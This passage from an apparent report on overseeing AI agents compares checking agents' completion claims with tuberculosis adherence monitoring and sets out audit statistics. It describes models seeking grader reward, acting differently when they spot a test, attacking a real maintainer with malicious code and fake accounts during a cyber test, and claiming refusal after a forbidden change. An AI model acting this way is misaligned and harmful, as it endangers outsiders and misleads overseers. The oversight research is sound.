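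To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the company's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the leaders prefer them

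If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would score about zero, and one that sided with the leaders would score below zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the preferences have to conflict because a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that the user likes them too, and use them for that reason.

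Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then faced a task it couldn't finish without that tool. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

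The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Training one open model to exploit its graders raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. Since the gap was already 33 points before that training, a positive gap alone isn't evidence of a strong tendency. The rise in o3's gap during training therefore matters more than the size of the gap at any one stage.

It is unclear whether the result generalizes. The o3 versions had received no safety training and all came from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's run.

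Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, whereas a trick for passing one set of tests helps only on those tests. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even when it was rare at the start. If the prediction is right, the broad training that makes agents useful may also make their reports less dependable.

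These differences give overseers of agents a stronger reason than clinics have to compare the proxy with a direct check. A clinic can act on every urine test result without making the test less accurate. But if developers use the results of hidden tests as a training reward, the agent may learn to satisfy those tests too, so developers need some checks whose results they never use in training.

Training also offers a remedy that clinics lack. If the grader in the invented example gave credit for 40% of admissions instead of 10%, admissions would rise from 50 to about 57 in the next 100 failures. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes the grader rewards. The model might then be honest only while it expected its honesty to be graded.

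### Recognising a test

The researchers in India visited patients on random days so that nobody could prepare by taking a pill. Random timing doesn't offer the same protection with an AI agent, which can recognise a test from the contents of the task. In one set of simulated exercises, models checked websites' security certificates to work out whether they had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

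Researchers built those exercises after an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked every time, even with 16 such additions. When asked about the same situation in a separate conversation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. Five of the other six models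 in this experiment also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

In the Indian home visits, asking patients when they had last missed a dose worked about as well as the phone record. These replays give reason to doubt that asking would work as well for AI agents, because a model's sensible answer to a question is poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

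Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

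A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can look very safe. Suppose it misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but might have done so less often if it had believed the targets were real people. A patient who expects a urine test has no similar reason to skip a pill, so surprise visits only have to guard against patients appearing to take their pills more reliably than they do.

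A model may also be able to recognise more than its written reasoning shows. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly a test of alignment. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

Random timing alone therefore does not hide a check from an agent. A constructed test also has to look like ordinary work, which becomes harder as models get better at spotting differences. Inspecting ordinary work after the agent has finished avoids this problem, because the task contains no sign of a test and the agent can no longer change the result.

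The AISI experiments concern attacks during cybersecurity challenges and don't show whether agents make fewer false completion claims when they suspect a test. Most measured rates of false claims come from benchmarks, so they could be lower or higher than the rates in real work. This is less of a concern for the rate that Yang and colleagues found in everyday coding.

### Complete logs and repeated runs

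No record captures a patient swallowing a pill at home, and a urine test covers only about the past two days. By contrast, a company can log every file its agent opens and every command it runs, then search the log months later. This weakens one of the main reasons for relying on proxies, that checking directly is too expensive.

Logs are harder to review than to keep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January 2026 that Anthropic found only in August.

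Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the filtered transcripts would need nearly 80 years of full-time work. After its own incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

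At this scale, another model has to do most of the reading, and the agent's written reasoning can mislead that model. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident, analysed earlier by Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. A log of the agent's actions is therefore better evidence of what it did than the agent's explanation.

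Overseers can also run an agent's task again, which is impossible with a patient's past dose. The AISI researchers could return to the point just before the attack, change the information the model had and see what happened. To learn whether a reminder or phone call makes a difference to patients, researchers need a trial with many people, and even then they can't see what one patient would have done without the reminder or call.

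A rerun doesn't always repeat the original behaviour, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Someone who ran that version once would most likely have concluded that the instruction worked. Replays also depend on a convincing simulation, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it too often suspected it was in a simulation.

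### Copies and new versions

Most patients miss doses for their own reasons, so one person's lapse is little help in predicting another's. But copies of a model share the same training and can make the same mistake whenever they are given the same kind of task.

Equipment can also cause shared errors in tuberculosis programmes, but a software failure that leaves a gap in every patient's record at once is easy to recognise. Shared errors by AI agents may leave no such pattern. If every copy of an agent overlooks the same kind of fault and reports success, the record looks the same as it would if all the work were sound.

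The AISI incident shows how unevenly failures can be spread between models. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The overall rate was 8%, but it was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models together.

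Shared errors also make a large sample less informative than it looks. Statisticians handle the same problem in trials that randomise whole clinics:

effective sample size = number of cases ÷ [1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within a group]

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 tasks, 100 of each of ten kinds, and the correlation between results for tasks of the same kind is 0.2. The sample provides only about as much information as 48 independent tasks. Checking new kinds of task would help more than checking more examples of the same ten.

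A reviewer that runs the same model as the agent might share its blind spots. Such a reviewer can still be useful, as in the robot tests, where GPT-6 Astra caught most of the false claims that Codex made even though Codex was running the same model. But a review by the same model may help less when that model misunderstands what it sees.

A new version can also make old error rates obsolete. The table gives the results of the 100 simulated scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues.

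| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
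| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

The rate fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it rose with each of the newer OpenAI models. An overseer who assumed that GPT-6 Astra would behave like GPT-5.5 would have been badly wrong, even allowing for Astra's suspicion that the tools were fake. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it held back mostly because of practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome.

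A company can replace the model behind thousands of agents in a day, whereas a clinic's patients don't all change at once. Measuring error rates regularly is therefore even more important for agents than for patients, and a new model version is a reason to measure again immediately.

Overseeing copies of an AI agent is easier than overseeing patients in one way. If developers find and correct the cause of a false claim, every copy of the new version can improve, whereas a health worker has to help each patient remember the pills separately.

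### Patients' interests and rights

Tuberculosis programmes monitor patients mainly to help them get well, and to protect the people around them from infection. If a problem is missing from the record, the patient is the person most likely to suffer. When an AI agent's report omits a problem, the harm falls on the user or someone else, so the overseer has less reason to weigh the agent's interests against the need to check it.

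False flags also harm patients more than agents. An unnecessary home visit can reveal an illness that a patient has kept from their family, while a false flag on an agent mostly wastes its overseer's time and money. A rule that flags three quarters of cases, as the strictest rule for missed calls did in India, would be intrusive for patients but might only be expensive for agents. In both settings, the staff who handle the flags may tire of false ones and start ignoring them.

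Patients and AI agents also call for different responses when a flag is correct. A patient who has stopped taking pills may need a phone, money for travel or help with side effects, and ending treatment would defeat the programme's purpose. A company can discard an agent's work, give the task to another model or stop using the agent.

Patients also have a say in how they are monitored. The researchers in India asked for consent before the surprise visits, and some patients declined. Overseers don't ordinarily ask an agent's permission to inspect its work, but they still have duties to the people whose information appears in the logs. In the AISI investigation, only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group worked from redacted versions. A test can also affect people outside it, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted, who had never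 agreed to take part.

For the same reasons, clinics should not copy the monitoring methods that suit agents. Continuous recording at home would track pill-taking far better than phone calls do, but many patients would refuse it, and some might forgo treatment to avoid it.

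## How to audit a proxy and act on what it shows

An overseer can find out how far to trust agents' reports by directly checking a random sample of finished tasks and comparing the results with what the agents reported. This audit gives estimates of the reports' sensitivity and specificity, and of how much work the agents really completed.

Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks in a month and they complete 90% of them. (All the numbers for this company are invented.) The agents' reports have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 25%, close to the 20% specificity that Smyth and colleagues found for file reviews.

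| | Agent claimed completion | Agent reported a problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Task not done | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,570 | 430 | 10,000 |

Before the audit, the overseer knows only the bottom row.

### Checking claims as well as flags

A busy overseer might check only the 430 flags. Of these, 250 (58%) would be right, so the checks would seem worthwhile. But the overseer would miss the other 750 of the 1,000 failures without knowing they existed. Thomas and colleagues avoided this mistake in India by also testing patients who had called. More than a third of the people whose tests found no isoniazid had called.

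Suppose the overseer instead draws 400 claims and 100 flags at random. About 31 of the 400 claims will be false, or 7.8%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.078 × 0.922 ÷ 400) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The month's 9,570 claims therefore include between about 500 and 1,000 false ones. About 58 of the 100 flags checked will be right, which suggests that about 250 of all 430 are. With 750 false claims, the midpoint of the range, specificity is 250 ÷ (250 + 750), or 25%, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 33% across the full range. If each check takes 15 minutes, the audit takes 125 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for checking every task.

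The overseer has to scale each sample up to the size of its group before combining them. The raw counts of 58 correct flags and 31 false claims would put specificity at 65%. That figure is far too high because the overseer checked almost a quarter of the flags but only 4% of the claims.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs when the result of a cheap test affects who receives the definitive one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to all 500 people gives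 an estimate of about 67 of 117, or 57%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this scaling as the Begg and Greenes method, which applies the proportions found among people who were checked to those who weren't. The method works only if nothing but the test result influenced who was checked. An overseer who chooses to check claims that look suspicious breaks this condition and will find more false claims than a random sample would contain.

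Checking a small sample of claims is also risky. In the cancer example, finding one cancer instead of five among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected figure from 57% to 87%. Similarly, an overseer who checked only 40 claims could easily find one false claim, which would give an estimated specificity of 51%, or five, which would give 17%.

### Making the checks fair

The people who check the work should not know what the agent reported. Such knowledge may have inflated the agreement between pillbox records and urine colour in one Chinese study. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether the items AI systems recommend exist in a catalogue, acknowledges a similar weakness. Its labelling form showed labellers an AI judge's verdict, which could sway their labels.

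*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, used blinded experts for its audit. The researchers chose 40 of the 60 cases partly by the automatic scorer's verdict, then reweighted the results to represent all such cases. Three AI models that read the reports agreed only moderately with the experts, so the paper uses the experts' figures. Blinding takes extra time because somebody has to remove the agent's report before the checker sees the work.

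Claims and flags also need the same check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a scan looks more accurate than it is when people with positive results get a better follow-up test than people with negative ones. An overseer who runs the program after a flag but just reads the code after a claim will likewise overlook false claims.

An overseer should report unresolved cases separately, because they may differ from the rest. Tuberculosis patients with no usable pillbox data, for example, dropped out of treatment far more often than other patients. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether 16 of the coding reports they sampled fell within their study's scope, so they left them out. They found unfaithful claims in 37% of the rest. If all 16 belonged in the sample, the true share could be from 36% to 39%.

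### Correcting the recorded rate

After an audit, the overseer can use its error rates to correct the records of later months. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for medical screening in 1978. If *p* is the share of tasks truly done and *r* is the share recorded as done, then *r* consists of finished tasks correctly recorded and unfinished tasks recorded by mistake:

*r* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

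Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives:

*r* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p* + 1 − specificity

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*p* = (*r* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, 95.7% of tasks are recorded as done, so *p* is (0.957 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.207 ÷ 0.23, or 90%. If the recorded rate falls to 93.4% the next month and the error rates stay the same, the corrected rate falls to 80%. A fall of 2.3 points in the record then reflects a fall of 10 points in finished work.

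The denominator is Youden's index. When it is small, the division magnifies any error in the numbers above it. With an index of 0.23, a recorded rate that is wrong by one point shifts the result by more than four. Errors in sensitivity matter almost as much:

| Estimated sensitivity | Corrected share of tasks done |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83% |
| 98% (the true value) | 90% |
| 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 104%, which is impossible |

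In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to AI models that judge other models' answers. The variance of the result grows with the inverse square of Youden's index. They estimate that for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that passes 30% of answers, about 200 human-checked answers would give a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. That judge's index is 0.6. With an index of 0.23 and everything else equal, the same precision would take about seven times as many checks.

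The correction is more reliable when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with an index of 0.84 to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704, assuming the rates were the same throughout. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human-labelled examples for estimating specificity for one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

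No formula can help if the monitor never raises a flag. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The same problem arises with the community health workers in Shenzhen who approved every treatment video. Their sensitivity was 100% and their specificity was zero, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

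### Combining an audit with an AI judge

When the overseer has a fresh random sample of all tasks, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is usually a better correction. It takes the difference between the recorded rate and the true rate in the sample and subtracts it from the recorded rate for all tasks. In a random sample of 500 of the company's tasks, about 95.7% would be recorded as done, but direct checks would find that 90% were, so the overseer would subtract 5.7 points from the overall recorded rate.

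*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large random samples. In this example, the paper's formulas give a margin of error of about 2.7 points for PPI and 7.5 points for Rogan-Gladen. But the overseer could get a margin of 2.6 points by just counting the finished tasks among the 500. The agents' reports are too inaccurate to improve the estimate.

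A refined version, PPI++, gives a weak proxy less weight. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula for the number of direct checks that the combined data are worth:

effective checks = direct checks ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − direct checks ÷ all tasks)]

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the record and the truth. Arawjo recommends using an AI judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 not worth using. For the invented agents ρ² is about 0.12, so 500 checks combined with the record would be only about as informative as 560 checks alone. For the calls that Thomas and colleagues compared with urine tests, it is about 0.05. Adding the phone records to a random set of urine tests would therefore tell a programme almost nothing more about how many patients take their pills, although the records help somewhat in choosing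 whom to visit.

A good AI judge can help much more. The accuracy Yang and colleagues report for FaithDetector implies a ρ² of about 0.75 for individual claims, so each human check could be as informative as up to four checks made without the judge. The gain may be smaller, because claims in the same report are often related.

Not all judges are this good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With all seven, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have been less precise than the same number of human votes alone, though it came close with Claude Opus 4.6. On an easier benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

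An AI judge can agree closely with people and still need the correction. Arawjo constructs an example in which an AI judge scores feedback on 60 practice job interviews, before and after a change meant to make the feedback plainer. The judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the change makes the feedback shorter, so the scores show no improvement. Yet they agree closely with human scores, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 15 human scores for each version, PPI shows that the change improved the feedback by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the 1.5 points built into the data.

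Arawjo recommends at least 30 direct checks for each group under comparison, all on examples that developers did not use to tune the judge. Reusing the tuning examples can make a judge look too accurate, as may have happened with the Ugandan video software. Developers therefore have to pay for two sets of human labels, one to tune the judge and one to check it.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence which cases people check next. An overseer who adds checks wherever failures turn up violates that assumption, and needs either one of the newer methods designed for adaptive checking or a separate random sample to estimate the overall rate.

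### Repeating the audit after a change

An old PPI correction can be wrong even if the agents report as accurately as before. If the company's true completion rate falls to 80%, the recorded rate will be 93.4%, and subtracting last month's 5.7 points gives 87.7%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 80% here only because sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

An AI judge's error rates can easily change when it grades a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 answered correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but both AI judges in the study were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When the Rogan-Gladen correction used the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded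 the true difference.

The Indian phone records show the same danger. Among patients with HIV, 60% had called recently and 83% had isoniazid in their urine. Thomas and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 48% in patients without HIV. Applying those error rates to the patients with HIV gives:

(0.60 + 0.48 − 1) ÷ (0.74 + 0.48 − 1) = 0.36

The corrected figure of 36% is much further from the truth than the original 60%. Applying the error rates from the patients with HIV to the other patients would give an estimate that 123% of them were taking their pills. The specificity of 48% comes from only about 20 people, so much of the difference between the groups may be chance, but an overseer with a small audit has the same problem.

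An overseer should therefore repeat the audit whenever the model or the kind of task changes. In the example, each repeat takes another 125 hours of checking. A company that changes models every month might prefer to check a smaller random sample every week, which spreads out the work but takes longer to produce a precise result for each new model.

### Finding rare faults

An audit can also look for rare but serious faults. If a fault is present in 1% of tasks, the chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 checks find no such fault, the overseer can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 1% of tasks. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks.

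Small samples reveal little about rare problems. The Philippine study of 99DOTS, for example, found too few people without isoniazid to estimate specificity. But larger samples take much longer to check. At 15 minutes each, 300 checks take 75 hours, while looking for a fault present in one task in a thousand would take about 3,000 checks and 750 hours.

These calculations apply to the work as a whole. If one kind of task makes up 5% of the total, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 examples of it. If 1% of those tasks contain a fault, the chance of seeing it in the sample is 14%. For tasks where mistakes would be especially harmful, the overseer needs a separate, larger sample.

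An agent that does a task safely once may not do so the next time. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run. No model caused damage in every run of any task. Among 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. In a separate group of five, the figure was 58%.

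Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an overseer would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. One clean run is weak evidence about later runs, just as one positive urine test is weak evidence about the rest of a patient's six months of treatment.

### Acting on flags

The number of flags has to stay within what staff can check. Suppose the company can make 700 direct checks a month and reserves 200 of them for random audits of claims. The remaining 500 are enough for all 430 flags. The company then adds a second AI model that catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It produces 966 more flags, of which 525 are right. This brings the total to 1,396, almost three times as many as staff can check.

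The company could hire more people, raise the cut-off for a flag, or begin with the tasks where a failure would do the most harm. The last two options mean that some failures will reach users. The Kenyan tuberculosis service faced a similar choice, because far more patients qualified for a call than staff could phone. Whatever the company chooses, it should keep the random audit when flags pile up, because it can only find out how many failures produce no flag through the audit.

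Starting with a step that takes little effort can reduce the workload. *Qualitative study exploring the feasibility of using medication monitors* describes South African clinics that began with text messages and moved on to phone calls, home visits and counselling if a patient's record did not improve. Health workers supported the approach but reported staff shortages and said delays in the system had caused some patients to receive incorrect messages. For agents, the first step could be an automatic search of the log. Smyth and colleagues used scripts to establish which files an agent had opened, without asking a person or another model to judge. Someone has to write a script for each kind of task, and the script can show that an agent opened a file but not that the agent reviewed the contents well.

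Staff should clear a flag only when they have evidence that the work is done, such as a database in the right state or a successful run of the case that used to fail. Indian health workers often relied on patients' word and cleared many correct flags. An agent's assurance is not enough either. Models from one family in Khurdi's study made a forbidden change while reporting that they had refused.

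Gathering this evidence takes time. Clearing the 180 mistaken flags in the example would take 45 hours at 15 minutes each. Correct flags take longer because someone also has to repair the work. Yang and colleagues found that after users challenged a false report, settling the matter took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. That excludes the time users spent reading and thinking.

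The company should also keep the agent's original report, the flag, and the reason for clearing the flag as separate entries. The five-country tuberculosis trials lost useful evidence when late pillbox data overwrote staff entries. Zhang and colleagues could diagnose their quality gate only because the system had kept an AI judge's notes. The notes described suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use them or the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, and it passed all 220. Keeping all these records takes storage and creates a privacy risk, because agents' logs can contain customers' personal information.

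Each flag needs a deadline and a person responsible for it. Alacapa and colleagues found that staff often entered manual doses too late to help the patient much. If nobody has checked a flagged task by the deadline, the company can pass it to someone else and hold back the work until it is checked. This also delays finished work, including the 180 tasks in the example that agents completed but flagged.

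Finally, the overseer should judge the system by how much faulty work reaches users rather than by how many flags staff close. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, the records improved but patients' outcomes did not. In the example, even if staff repair every failure that an agent flags, 750 of the 10,000 tasks (7.5%) will reach users unfinished.

To test whether a new procedure lowers that figure, the company could apply it to a random half of the tasks and audit both halves. It would need to check about 590 tasks in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.5% to 3.75%. If staff would carry the new habits over to the other half, the company would have to randomise whole teams and check more tasks. Liu and colleagues, who similarly randomised whole counties, calculated that 23 areas averaging about 108 patients each would give an 83% chance of detecting a 40% reduction in poor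 outcomes.
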